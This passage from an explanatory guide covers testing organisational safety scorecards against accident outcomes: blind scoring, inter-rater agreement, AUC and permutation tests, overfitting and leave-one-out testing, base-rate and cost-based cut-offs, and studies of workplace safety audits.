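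A document that predates the scoring date can still be unfair to use if it became public because of the accident. Suppose the inspector scores the Texas City refinery as of 1 January 2005. The safety plan that warned of a death is from March, so the inspector can't use it. The consultants' survey from late 2004 passes the date rule, but outsiders can read about it because the report on the explosion described it. A refinery that never exploded might have had an equally alarming survey that was never published. The inspector can use the Texas City survey only if the search would have found a similar one at a comparison refinery.

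### A procedure for blind scoring

PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, advises hiding the patient's outcome from people who classify diagnostic mistakes and having an independent panel assess the process of care in a structured way. To apply this to the scorecard, the inspector needs a compiler to collect the evidence and separate raters to score the cases.

1. **Fix the date.** For the chemical plants, this is the register date.
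2. **Admit only earlier documents.** The compiler keeps documents written on or before that date and leaves out inquiry findings, later interviews and anything that someone revised afterwards.
3. **Search equally hard.** The compiler works through the same list of archives for every company, with the same limit on hours, and logs searches that found nothing. Files that only an inquiry could obtain stay out unless the compiler can get the equivalent for the comparison cases.
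4. **Remove identifying details.** The compiler replaces names, places, dates and brands with neutral labels, and retypes pages that carry an exhibit number or a court stamp.
5. **Use two blind raters.** Neither rater knows the outcomes or sees the other's scores. They score every company on item 1, then every company on item 2 in a new order, so that it is harder to form an overall impression of a company and score it accordingly.
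6. **Record the evidence.** For each score, the rater notes the document and the passage that justify it, or the record that should have contained the practice and didn't.
7. **Settle disagreements by rule.** A third blind rater scores the disputed item, and the majority decides. If all three choose different codes, the item is "unknown". The inspector keeps the first two raters' original scores.

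Settling disagreements by discussion would be quicker, but the more senior or stubborn rater may win. The inspector can allow a correction without a third rater if one rater simply missed a page.

The compiler is the most likely source of hindsight bias, because someone who reads inquiry reports to find older documents will learn what happened. A written search list limits how much that knowledge affects which documents the compiler selects. The inspector can also ask a second person to repeat the search for a few companies and compare the results.

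### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the share of companies on which the raters agree. But two raters who guessed would sometimes agree as well. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved. Suppose they score the twelve companies on item 5, anonymous reporting:

| | Rater 2: present | Rater 2: absent | All |
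|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: present | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Rater 1: absent | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| All | 6 | 6 | 12 |

They agree on 5 + 4 = 9 companies, or 75%. Rater 1 marks the practice present at 7/12 of the companies and rater 2 at 6/12. If their scores were unrelated, they would both say "present" for 7/12 × 6/12 of the companies and both say "absent" for 5/12 × 6/12, which makes 50% agreement by chance. So

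kappa = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5.

This figure is higher than the one for the two auditors of the universal audit, but below the usual target of 0.70. It is also very imprecise because it comes from only twelve companies, and its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 1. Pooling all 120 scores, ten for each company, would give a more useful estimate.

Kappa can be low even when raters rarely disagree. If both raters mark the practice present at nine companies, rater 1 alone marks it at two and rater 2 alone at one, they again agree on 75%. But chance agreement is now 78%, so kappa falls slightly below zero. When nearly every company has a practice, a few disagreements between raters can outweigh the real differences between companies. The inspector should therefore report the full table next to kappa.

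Disagreement between raters on individual items makes the total score less reliable. If all ten items have a kappa of 0.5 and each practice is present at about half of the companies, the raters differ on a quarter of the scores. If their errors are independent, each rater contributes half of this, so each item adds 0.125 to the error variance of a rater's total. Ten items add 1.25, which makes the typical error √1.25, or about 1.1 points. A company whose true score is 6 could easily get a 5 and fall below the cut-off.

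The size of this drop in AUC depends on whether the items tend to occur together. The table assumes that perfect ratings would give an AUC of 0.82 and that the totals are roughly bell-shaped, with the same spread in both groups.

| Correlation between items | Variance of one rater's total | Share due to error | AUC with one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 50% | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 9.25 | 14% | 0.80 |

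Averaging the two raters' totals halves the error variance, which would raise the 0.74 to about 0.77. These figures are too high if a rater's errors are correlated across items, for example because the rater dislikes a company and marks it down throughout. Such errors add up instead of cancelling out.

A high kappa doesn't rule out outcome leakage, because two raters may agree perfectly just because they both know about the explosion. Random disagreement pulls the AUC towards 0.5, while leakage pushes it up, so the inspector has to check for both.

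Kappa requires at least two raters, which some published scoring schemes lack. Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, present a five-level scale for how maturely an organisation manages employees who use personal AI accounts at work. They acknowledge that they could not measure inter-rater reliability because only one researcher coded the literature behind the scale, and they make double coding with Cohen's kappa a priority for future work. They also say that their model is not empirical and that they did not test whether it would have prevented the incidents they discuss.

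One of those incidents shows why the date rule matters. In 2023, three Samsung engineers entered confidential material into ChatGPT, which the company had allowed staff to use. Samsung then banned the tool. Bello and Hastings place Samsung at level 1 or 2 of their scale and cite the ban as evidence, since prohibition is the lowest level. The low level may well be right, but a rater would have to justify it from the policies and controls Samsung had before the leak. If the ban counted as evidence, an otherwise identical company without a leak might score higher because it had no reason to ban the tool.

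### Where blinding fails

Raters can recognise some cases even when the compiler carefully removes the names. An engineer who reads about a crewed launch in unusually cold weather and a dispute over rubber seals will think of *Challenger*. Removing those details would hide the case better, but raters may need them to score an item on whether managers listen to engineers. Raters are also more likely to recognise a disaster than an uneventful year at an ordinary plant, so recognition affects the two groups unequally.

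The inspector can check whether raters recognised the cases by asking each one, after the scoring, to name any company they recognised and to guess which companies had a fatal accident. A rater guessing at random on twelve companies would get ten or more right only about 2% of the time. A rater could do that well by recognising the cases, but also because the practices really do predict accidents, so the names are more informative than the guesses. If the AUC is 0.82 across all twelve cases but close to 0.5 among the unrecognised ones, recognition is a likely explanation, although so few cases can't establish it. Raters from another country or industry may recognise fewer companies.

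Language models can score hundreds of files cheaply and without fatigue, but their training data may include the inquiry report, news coverage of the accident and books about its causes. A model's scores for a famous case could therefore reflect information about the outcome that isn't in the compiler's file. Instructing the model to ignore that information doesn't guarantee that it will. The training data may also include almost nothing about the comparison company, so the bias may affect the two companies' scores unequally.

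Caplan and colleagues' method of writing twin cases suggests a way to test whether knowledge of the outcome affects a model's scores. The inspector gives the model several versions of each file that differ only in a label, such as the real company name, an invented name, or a false statement about whether the plant later had an accident. Because the evidence is the same in every version, a difference in scores shows that the label is affecting them. The inspector can also give human raters the false-outcome version, provided that each rater sees only one version of a file and that these scores stay out of the validation.

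Passing this test doesn't prove that the model scored the case without using knowledge of the outcome, since it may recognise the case from details that remain in every version. Requiring a quotation for each score gives some protection, because a program can check that the quoted words are in the file, but this check can't show whether knowledge of the accident influenced the choice of words.

Two runs of one model, or two models trained on the same inquiry report, may produce a high kappa even though knowledge of the outcome has influenced both sets of scores. At least one rater should therefore be a person who has not recognised the case.

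The cleanest solution is to use a model that has no internet access and whose training data ends before the accident. This works only for recent accidents. For Texas City in 2005, a model trained only on text written by the scoring date might be too weak to read the files reliably.

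## Measuring how well the score separates cases and setting a cut-off

Suppose blind raters gave the twelve companies the totals in the first example: 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 for the failure cases, and 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 9 for the comparison cases. The inspector has to work out how well the totals separate the two groups, how much of that separation could be chance, and how low a total has to be before anyone acts on it.

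### Counting the pairs

The table breaks down the AUC of 0.82 from the first example by failure case. Each failure case gets one credit for every comparison case with a higher total and half a credit for every tie.

| Failure case | Total | Scores lower | Ties | Scores higher | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5.5 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
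| E | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| F | 8 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| All | | 28 | 3 | 5 | 29.5 |

Company F loses more credits than the other five combined, and if the inspector left it out, the AUC would rise to 27/30, or 0.90.

Each cut-off turns the same totals into a sensitivity and a specificity. The first example used 6 and 7. Two more are useful for later:

| Flag totals below | Sensitivity | Specificity |
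|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2/6 (33%) | 6/6 (100%) |
| 6 | 4/6 (67%) | 5/6 (83%) |
| 7 | 5/6 (83%) | 4/6 (67%) |
| 9 | 6/6 (100%) | 2/6 (33%) |

The cut-offs at 6 and 7 each classify nine of the twelve companies correctly, so these figures alone are no reason to prefer one to the other.

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reject some researchers' claim that AUC is misleading when the outcome is rare, because AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases and does so whatever the base rate. They accept that it leaves a lot out. For example, dividing every predicted risk by 100 would make the risks absurdly low but leave the AUC unchanged. They also say that no value of AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

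### How much luck could explain

A permutation test gives the probability of getting an AUC this high by chance. If the totals were unrelated to accidents, any six of the twelve would be equally likely to belong to the failure cases. There are 924 ways to pick six from twelve, and 36 of them give an AUC of at least 0.82, so the probability is 36/924, or 3.9%. If no two totals tie, only one of the 924 ways gives the failure cases the six lowest totals, so the probability of perfect separation by chance is about 0.1%.

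Perfect separation is strong evidence only if the twelve cases are independent. Suppose that the failure cases come from three organisations with two accidents each, that the comparison cases come from three other organisations with two cases each, and that both cases from an organisation always get the same total. Perfect separation then only requires the three failure organisations to score below the other three. There are 20 ways to pick three organisations from six, so this happens by chance 1 time in 20. If the two totals from an organisation are merely similar, the probability is somewhere between 1/924, the value for independent cases, and 1/20.

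The inspector can deal with this by shuffling whole organisations in the permutation test. Suppose A and B had the same owner, as did C and D, and so on to K and L. Then 2 of the 20 ways of labelling the owners give an AUC of at least 0.82, so the probability rises from 3.9% to 10% even though the totals are the same.

A confidence interval better shows how uncertain the AUC estimate is. The AUC of 0.82 has a 95% interval from about 0.57 to 1, using a standard approximation that is crude for such small groups. With 50 independent cases in each group, the same AUC would have an interval from 0.74 to 0.90.

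The intervals for sensitivity and specificity are even wider. By the exact binomial method, flagging four of six failure cases is compatible with a true sensitivity from 22% to 96%, and leaving five of six comparison cases unflagged is compatible with a true specificity from 36% to over 99%.

A scorecard that flags all six of six past failure cases could still miss almost half of failures in general. A cut-off with a true sensitivity of s flags six out of six independent cases with probability s⁶. This probability is 2.5% when s is 54%, so 54% is the lower limit of the exact 95% interval. If the six cases came from three organisations with identical totals, the evidence would amount to three out of three, and the lower limit would be 29%. To get the lower limit above 90%, the inspector would need 36 independent failure cases and would have to flag every one.

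*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for judging medical prediction models, distinguishes this kind of imprecision from bias, which is a systematic error in the estimate. More cases would fix the imprecision, but not necessarily the bias that arises when an inspector picks items after seeing which companies failed.

### Choosing items after seeing the outcomes

Suppose the inspector starts with 40 candidate items instead of ten, scores all twelve companies on them, and then looks for the items that separate the failure cases from the comparison cases. An item matches a company if the company is a failure case and lacks the practice, or is a comparison case and has it. Suppose also that none of the items is related to accidents, so each has a 50% chance of matching any given company.

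Of the 4,096 possible patterns of matches across twelve outcomes, 220 + 66 + 12 + 1 = 299 (7.3%) contain at least nine matches. Among 40 items, the inspector should therefore expect about three to match that often by chance, and has a 95% probability of finding at least one. If the inspector also allows items to count in reverse, for example by treating frequent drills as a sign of trouble, the expected number is about six.

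Combining the best items makes things worse. The best ten of the 40 items will match about 8.2 companies each on average, and a scorecard made from them will have an AUC of about 0.96 on the twelve cases, much higher than the 0.82 of the inspector's honestly built scorecard. On new companies, the ten-item scorecard's AUC will be 0.5, which is no better than chance.

Choosing the cut-off after seeing the totals has the same effect on a smaller scale. A worthless total with a cut-off fixed in advance to flag half of all companies gets at least nine of twelve cases right about 7% of the time. If the inspector picks whichever cut-off works best on the twelve cases, this rises to 24%, assuming no ties. The invented scorecard got nine of twelve right, so it matters whether the inspector chose the cut-off of 6 before or after seeing the totals. Fitting the weights as well would add to the problem,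 and Dawes's results are a reason not to do so with such a small sample.

An inspector can overfit without running a search. Rewording an ambiguous item until company F loses a point, or dropping a "bad" item on which the comparison cases did poorly, uses the outcomes just as a search would. These decisions are harder to correct for because nobody knows how many alternatives the inspector would have considered.

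### Leave-one-out testing

The remedy is to test the scorecard on companies that were not used to build it. Simon (2003), in *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data*, praises a study of lymphoma patients that used two-thirds of its samples to develop a prediction rule. The researchers settled every detail of the rule before looking at the remaining third, and changed nothing afterwards. With twelve companies, though, the same split would leave only four for testing.

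Leave-one-out testing gets more out of a small sample by holding out one company at a time:

1. Set company A aside.
2. Choose the items and the cut-off from scratch, using only the other eleven companies.
3. Apply the resulting scorecard to A and record whether it classifies A correctly.
4. Put A back, set B aside and start again, until every company has had a turn.
5. Count the errors.

This produces twelve slightly different scorecards, which Simon explains are used only to estimate the error rate. The scorecard for future use is made from all twelve companies, and the estimated error rate applies to the method used to make it.

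A common mistake at the second step is to choose the items once, from all the cases, and leave a company out only when setting the weights or the cut-off. Simon describes a simulation that shows how much this distorts the results. Researchers generated random measurements of 6,000 genes for 20 imaginary patients and labelled ten patients "class 1" and ten "class 2". The classes did not really differ, so an unbiased test should give about ten errors.

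| Method of testing | Errors out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Build and test the rule on the same 20 patients | None in 98.2% of simulated datasets |
| Choose the genes from all 20, then leave one out | None in 90.2% of simulated datasets |
| Leave one out, then choose the genes | Median of 11 |

Leaving one patient out was almost useless when the genes had already been chosen using all the patients. Even with the correct method, which leaves the patient out before choosing the genes, the number of errors per dataset ranged from 0 to 20, so a good leave-one-out result from a small sample can still be luck.

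The same mistake appears in real studies. In a breast cancer study that Simon discusses, the improper method gave an error rate of 27% among patients who stayed free of disease for five years (12 of 44), and the proper method gave 41% (18 of 44). The researchers reported both, but put the proper one only in the supplementary results on a website. *Molecular signatures from omics data* describes the literature as "rife" with such errors, and notes that the improper method can give a perfect score even when researchers assign the labels at random.

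When the inspector sets company C aside, they must also remove any checklist item they took from C's accident. They should set related cases aside together.

Trying several scorecards and keeping the one with the best leave-one-out result also means choosing after seeing the results. To address this, Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tested a two-loop procedure. In the inspector's case, the outer loop would set one company aside, and the inner loop would compare the scorecards using only the other eleven. The inspector would then test the best scorecard on the company set aside.

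Leave-one-out testing can also be too harsh. If the inspector sets aside a failure case, 5 of the remaining 11 companies are failures (45%), compared with 6 of 11 (55%) if the inspector sets aside a comparison case. A statistical model that leans towards the average will therefore predict slightly less risk for each failure case than for each comparison case, which is backwards. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) found that, for this reason, logistic regression on random data got an average AUC of 0.23 instead of the expected 0.5.

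Their fix is to also drop one random case of the opposite kind each time, so the inspector would always work from five failures and five comparisons. Across 49 real datasets, this raised the median AUC from 0.74 to 0.81. The bias matters most for models with little predictive power, and an AUC of 0.3 from leave-one-out testing does not prove that a scorecard ranks cases backwards.

An inspector who fixed the items, weights and cut-off in advance doesn't need to leave companies out, because there is nothing to refit. The plain AUC is then a fair estimate, provided that the items don't come from the twelve accidents themselves. Equal weights have this practical advantage regardless of how well they predict.

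### From a balanced sample to a real probability

In the sample, four of the five companies that scored below 6 had a fatal accident. As the first example showed, that 80% depends on the inspector's choice of equal numbers of failures and comparisons. It is far too high as an estimate of the chance that the next company scoring below 6 will have a fatal accident.

Even a better scorecard, with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity at its cut-off, would usually be wrong when it flagged a company. Among 10,000 companies with a 2% base rate, it would flag 180 of the 200 that go on to have a fatal accident and 1,960 of the 9,800 that don't, so 180 of its 2,140 flags, or 8.4%, would be right. At the same sensitivity, it would need a specificity of about 98% for half of its flags to be right.

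Converting a probability from the sample into a real one is easiest with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

real odds = sample odds × (odds of failure in the population / odds of failure in the sample).

An 80% probability is odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The odds of failure are 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204 in the population and 0.5/0.5 = 1 in the sample, so the real odds are 4 × 0.0204 = 0.082, a probability of about 7.5%. Counting companies in the first example's table of 3,000 gave the same answer.

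Political scientists who study wars also have to work with rare events. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) studies events that can be thousands of times rarer than non-events. The example in *ReLogit* (Tomz, King and Zeng, 2003) is a dataset of over a quarter of a million pairs of countries, only a few of them at war. Researchers can collect data on every pair at war and a tiny fraction of the peaceful pairs, then correct the estimated probabilities. This saves up to 99% of data collection costs.

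The correction needs a base rate from outside the sample. According to its manual, Zelig, a statistics package that includes King and Zeng's method, lets users who are unsure of the base rate enter a lower and an upper bound. If the inspector knew only that the base rate was between 1% and 4%, the 80% would become a range of 3.9% to 14%.

The result could also be wrong for two other reasons. The sample odds of 4 come from only five flagged companies, and flagging one more comparison case would have lowered the odds to 2 and the corrected probability to 3.9%. The inspector also matched the comparison cases to the failures on process and exposure. If plants with unusually dangerous processes tend to score differently from the rest, the scorecard's specificity in the whole industry will differ from that in the sample, and the correction would need a separate base rate for each kind of plant.

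### Setting the cut-off from costs

A common way to choose a cut-off is to maximise the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. In the example, the index is 0.5 at both 6 and 7, so it doesn't show which is better. Van Calster and colleagues object to the index because it treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine. At a 2% base rate, maximising it implicitly means accepting up to 49 false alarms for every accident flagged.

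They recommend basing the cut-off on the decision it will inform. Their example, ADNEX, is a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and helps surgeons decide whether to do a more extensive operation. A common threshold is 10%. Using it means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each one on a malignant tumour, which treats the benefit of the right operation as nine times the harm of an unnecessary one. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%, so reasonable people can disagree a good deal about how to weigh that benefit against that harm.

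To do the same for the scorecard, the inspector first has to say what happens to a flagged company. Suppose it gets an extra inspection that costs $25,000, and that these inspections prevent one in ten of the fatal accidents that would otherwise have happened. If preventing a fatal accident is worth $10 million, inspecting a company that was heading for one is worth $1 million on average, or $975,000 after subtracting the cost of the inspection. That is 39 times the cost of a false alarm, so the inspector should accept up to 39 false alarms for each additional company flagged that was heading for an accident. This means flagging any company whose risk is above 1/40, or 2.5%.

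The next table applies the sample's results to 3,000 companies, of which 60 will have a fatal accident.

| Flag totals below | Accidents flagged | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra accident flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 40 | 490 | 24.5 |
| 7 | 50 | 980 | 49 |
| 9 | 60 | 1,960 | 98 |

Raising the cut-off from 4 to 6 adds 24.5 false alarms for each extra accident caught, which is within the limit of 39. Raising it from 6 to 7 adds 49, which exceeds the limit, so the best cut-off is 6. If the inspection cost only $15,000, the limit would be about 66 and the best cut-off would be 7.

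Van Calster and colleagues use net benefit to check that a model is better than treating everyone the same. They subtract the number of false positives, weighted by their relative harm, from the number of true positives, then divide by the number of people. Before that division, a cut-off of 6 gives 40 − 490/39 = 27.4, equivalent to flagging 27 accidents with no false alarms. Inspecting nobody gives 0, and inspecting all 3,000 companies is worse, at 60 − 2,940/39 = −15.4.

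A more drastic response calls for a lower cut-off. Suppose a flag meant shutting the plant for two years, which would certainly prevent the accident but cost $2 million. The benefit of a correct flag would be $8 million, or four times the cost of a false alarm, and only the cut-off at 4 would qualify. Even that relies on the zero in the false-alarm column, which comes from six comparison cases. If the true false-alarm rate at that cut-off were 5%, there would be 147 false alarms for 20 accidents, or about seven per accident, and the inspector shouldn't shut any plant based on the score.

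The dollar figures are invented, and people may object to putting a price on a death. But any cut-off implies some ratio between the costs of the two kinds of error, even if the inspector refuses to choose one, and other people can't challenge that ratio unless it is stated.

### Reporting the plain total

Readers of a published scorecard often use it for different decisions. An insurer, a regulator and a job applicant may all read it, and missed failures and false alarms harm each of them to different degrees. A label such as "high-risk" depends on someone else's judgement of how much each error matters, so the plain total is more useful to them.

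The total also contains information that the label leaves out. With a cut-off at 6, companies with totals of 2 and 5 are both labelled "high-risk" and a company with 6 is not, even though a typical rating error could be larger than the gap between 5 and 6. Publishing the total, with the range it could take given the missing evidence, would make this visible.

It does leave readers to guess what a total means. The inspector could give the risk for each band of totals, but twelve cases are too few for that. Totals of 7 and above have one failure and four comparisons, which after correction is a risk of about 0.5%. Totals of 4 to 6 have three failures and two comparisons, or about 3%. Totals of 2 and 3 have two failures and no comparisons, so the formula gives a risk of 100%, which is obviously wrong.

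With so few cases, the inspector should probably publish the totals and the test results, and leave the choice of cut-off to people who have a specific action in mind. If capacity limits the action, they may not need a cut-off. For example, a regulator with enough staff for 300 extra inspections can start from the lowest total and work up.

### What medical guidance asks for

Medicine has more experience than safety management with prediction scores that looked good but later proved unreliable. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a study of a prediction model should report, whether the model is a simple regression or a neural network. PROBAST+AI helps readers judge how far to trust such a study, with 16 questions about how researchers developed the model and 18 about how they tested it. Both are for healthcare, but much of their content also applies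 to scorecards of organisations.

| Guidance | What the inspector would report |
|---|---|
| Define the outcome and the time horizon (TRIPOD+AI) | A fatal process accident within two years of the scoring date |
| Describe any blinding of those who assess predictors or outcomes (TRIPOD+AI) | Who knew which companies had failed, and how many the raters recognised |
| Justify the sample size (TRIPOD+AI) | Why there were only six failures, and how wide the intervals are as a result |
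| Explain how missing data were handled (TRIPOD+AI) | The number of "unknown" scores in each group, and the result under the least favourable assumption |
| Describe variation between clusters (TRIPOD+AI) | Results by owner and by industry |
| Explain how thresholds were identified (TRIPOD+AI) | The costs behind the cut-off, and the date on which the inspector chose it |
| Were the predictors available when the model would be used? (PROBAST+AI) | Confirmation that all evidence predates the scoring date |
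| Did the test avoid relying only on the data used for development? (PROBAST+AI) | Whether any item came from the twelve accidents |
| Did resampling repeat every step of development? (PROBAST+AI) | Whether leave-one-out testing included the choice of items |

For studies that artificially balance the number of people with and without the outcome, PROBAST+AI also includes questions on whether the researchers recalibrated the model afterwards and whether they tested it on data without the artificial balance. The inspector's sample is balanced by design, so any probability in the report should come with the base-rate correction.

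Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the predictions for each outcome group. A calibration plot compares predicted risks with what happened, which is useful because a model can rank people well and still get the risks wrong. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. The inspector can't draw a useful calibration plot from twelve companies, but one small table listing all twelve totals by group lets readers check everything else.

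Collins and colleagues say that the TRIPOD+AI checklist covers reporting and isn't a tool for judging quality, so an inspector could disclose every weakness in the twelve-case test and still have a weak test. They also prefer "evaluation" to "validation" because "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model". A scorecard that does well on chemical plants from 2000 to 2018 has been tested only on those plants in those years.

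### What to fix in advance

*Molecular signatures from omics data* says that researchers must have their prediction rule "locked down" once they finish building it. The inspector can do this with a dated document that someone else holds, written before anyone compares the scores with the outcomes. It should contain:

- the items, their scoring rules and directions, and any must-pass items
- the outcome, the time window and the population of companies
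- the rule for choosing cases and the number of each kind
- which cases count as related
- how to treat missing evidence
- the main result to report, such as the AUC with a permutation test that shuffles whole owners
- the cut-off, if there is one, with the costs behind it
- the base rate and where it comes from

If the inspector later finds a better item or cut-off, the report can mention it as an idea to test on companies outside the twelve.

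## How workplace safety audits fared against injury records

Researchers have compared workplace audit scores with injury records since the 1980s. Audits have probably been tested directly more often than any other kind of safety scorecard, but the results conflict.

| Audit | Cases | Timing | Did better scores go with fewer injuries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Safety Rating, South African mines | 33 work sites | Apparently the same years, 1985 and 1986 | No clear link |
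| NOSA five-star system, South African manufacturing | 234 companies | The same years, 1997 to 1999 | Mostly |
| Workwell, Ontario | 1,240 firms | Scores first | Generally not |
| Certificate of Recognition, Alberta | Certified firms, 2006 to 2015 | Apparently the same year | Yes, except at small firms |
| Trial audit, Ontario mines | 6 mines | Injuries mostly first | Yes |

An audit score can only predict injuries that happen after the audit. Workwell most clearly meets this condition, and researchers generally found no link between its audit scores and later injuries.

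### Star ratings in South African mines

The International Loss Control Institute, a US organisation, published the first manual for its International Safety Rating in 1978. Auditors worked through hundreds of questions, almost 1,000 in the version for mines, and awarded up to five stars. Eisner and Leger (1988), whose results Bigelow and Robson review, correlated the stars with accident rates at 33 work sites. If the rating worked, sites with more stars would have lower accident rates, and the correlations would be negative.

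| | 1985 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Fatality rate | −0.14 | −0.23 |
| Reportable injury rate | 0.07 | 0.02 |

None of the four correlations differs significantly from zero, but this is weak evidence that the rating is useless. With 33 sites, a correlation of −0.23 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.53 to 0.12. Bigelow and Robson suspect that each year's figure may cover only half the sites. If so, the interval is −0.64 to 0.28.

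The mines' ratings also hardly varied. In 1986, 58% of mines had five stars and another 27% had four. If a group has k times the normal spread of scores, a correlation of r shrinks to

rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²).

With half the normal spread, a correlation of −0.4 would become −0.21, which is close to what Eisner and Leger found for deaths in 1986.

Hedlund (2014), in *The relationship between the implementation of voluntary Five-Star occupational health and safety*, argues on these grounds that the result does not prove there was no effect. He makes the same objection to a 1991 analysis in which Guastello found no discernible effect on accident rates in South African gold mines, Australian coal mines and North American industry. Guastello later retracted his significance tests for a different reason.

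The lack of spread is a better excuse for the test's result than for the rating system, because auditors were giving top marks to mines that still had a lot to improve. Several five-star mines regularly had several deaths a year. Five stars required at least 90% in every element, which Eisner and Leger considered close to perfection for a mine. They suspected that the auditing was biased but could not prove it. In 1995, a public inquiry into South African mine safety reported that large disasters had kept happening at mines with high ratings, and it saw no basis for encouraging mines to adopt such systems.

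### The NOSA five-star system

South Africa's National Occupational Safety Association (NOSA) developed a star system that drew heavily on the International Safety Rating. In the version Hedlund studied, auditors scored about 300 components, grouped into 72 elements, to get an "effort" score from 0 to 100%. The stars also depended on the company's rate of disabling incidents, usually measured over the previous 365 days. An incident was disabling if it made a worker miss at least one shift. Five stars required an effort score of at least 91% and no more than one disabling incident per 200,000 hours worked. A company with an effort score of 92% and a rate of 2.5 would get only three stars.

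Hedlund sent questionnaires to all 399 manufacturing companies that NOSA had rated between 1997 and 1999, and got 234 usable replies. He asked only about deaths and permanently disabling injuries, because these are harder to hide than minor ones. The "expected" deaths below are those the companies would have had at the national rate for manufacturing. Rates are per 10,000 workers per year.

| Rating | Deaths | Expected deaths | Death rate | Rate of permanently disabling injuries |
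|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three stars or fewer | 5 | 5.4 | 1.19 | 10.0 |
| Four stars | 15 | 12.8 | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| Five stars | 9 | 13.5 | 0.86 | 4.63 |
| NOSCAR | 0 | 5.9 | 0 | 2.43 |

He concluded that the stars are a "sound although imperfect predictor" of injury rates. This seems too generous for deaths. NOSCAR was an award for the best five-star company in a region. A company could compete for it only if it had no fatal injuries, and lost it if it broke the entry criteria. The zero in the table is therefore largely a result of the rules. The other companies had 29 deaths, compared with 32 expected at the national rate. This comparison understates the ratings' value a little, because it excludes companies partly for having had no deaths. The gap between four and five stars could also be luck. If both groups had the same risk, the four-star companies would have at least 15 of the 24 deaths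 about 13% of the time.

The evidence is much stronger for permanently disabling injuries, of which the companies reported 107, compared with 419 expected. But these were self-reported, while the expected figure came from compensation statistics, and companies with few stars were less likely to reply. Hedlund found it remarkable that NOSA companies did so much better on disabling injuries than on deaths. He suggested that the national statistics may be inaccurate or that deaths have different causes. The same pattern could also appear if the companies under-reported injuries.

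Even if star ratings predict injuries, the safety practices may not be the reason, because the ratings are partly based on past injuries. Hedlund compared injury rates across star ratings, not effort scores, so his results can't show whether the practices alone predict injuries.

### Workwell

Ontario's Workwell audit had 122 items in 17 elements. Researchers linked the audits of 1,240 firms from 2007 to 2010 to their workers' compensation claims, but could not establish that the scores predicted later claims.

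The items did fit together well. The researchers measured this with the Kuder-Richardson coefficient, which is high when firms that have one practice in an element tend to have the others too. For k yes/no items that are equally common and correlate at r on average, it equals

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.83 for every element. The average element had about seven items, and for an element of that length an alpha of 0.83 means the items correlated with one another at about 0.41 on average. The audit was therefore measuring something consistently, but alpha could be equally high whether that was how well a firm manages safety or how well it keeps records.

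Claims depend partly on luck, which might seem to explain the result. Suppose the average firm expects one claim in the follow-up period, and firms' true risks have a standard deviation of 0.5 claims. If claims arrive at random, luck contributes 1 to their variance and differences in true risk contribute 0.25. Only 20% of the variance is then predictable, so even a perfect measure of risk would correlate with claims at √0.2, or about 0.45. An audit that correlated with true risk at −0.3 would correlate with claims at about −0.13.

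The random error in a correlation is about 0.18 in a sample of 33 mines, so a link that weak could not be distinguished from chance. With 1,240 firms, the error is about 0.03. On these made-up figures, the Workwell study would very probably have found such a link if there had been one. Its negative result is therefore stronger evidence than Eisner and Leger's, although some elements or types of claim may be exceptions.

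### Certificates of Recognition

Canadian provinces run voluntary programmes in which employers earn a Certificate of Recognition (COR) by passing a safety audit. Whether certified firms are safer than uncertified ones is a separate question from whether certified firms with higher audit scores have fewer injuries.

In *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program*, McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues (2018) compared audit scores with injury rates among certified firms in Alberta. They sorted the firms into five bands by average audit score in a given year, from 80–84% up to 100%. After adjusting for sector, firm size and other differences, they found higher injury rates at lower scores. They found no such link for the shorter audit used by firms with up to ten employees, where almost half of the audits scored 100%. The study included no firms below 80%, so its results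 don't cover firms that fail the audit.

The Partnership for Work, Health and Safety, the University of British Columbia research group that carried out this work, found a similar link between COR scores and injuries in Ontario. Workwell scores in the province generally had no such link. The difference has several possible explanations, since the programmes covered different firms and used different questions, and firms choose whether to apply for COR.

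In British Columbia, the Partnership studied the COR audit for construction firms. Scores were high and some elements hardly varied, but the elements on hazard assessment and control, training and communication, and investigations and reporting accounted for differences in the overall score and strongly predicted injury rates. According to the trade site ConstructConnect, hazard assessment and investigations were also among the most significant elements in Ontario. Those two are therefore better candidates for a scorecard than most, though the same researcher, Christopher McLeod, led the work in both provinces.

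The Partnership also picked out 21 smaller parts of the British Columbia audit that together best predicted injury rates. These still need to be tested on firms whose data weren't used to choose them.

### Eleven companies, six mines and five mines

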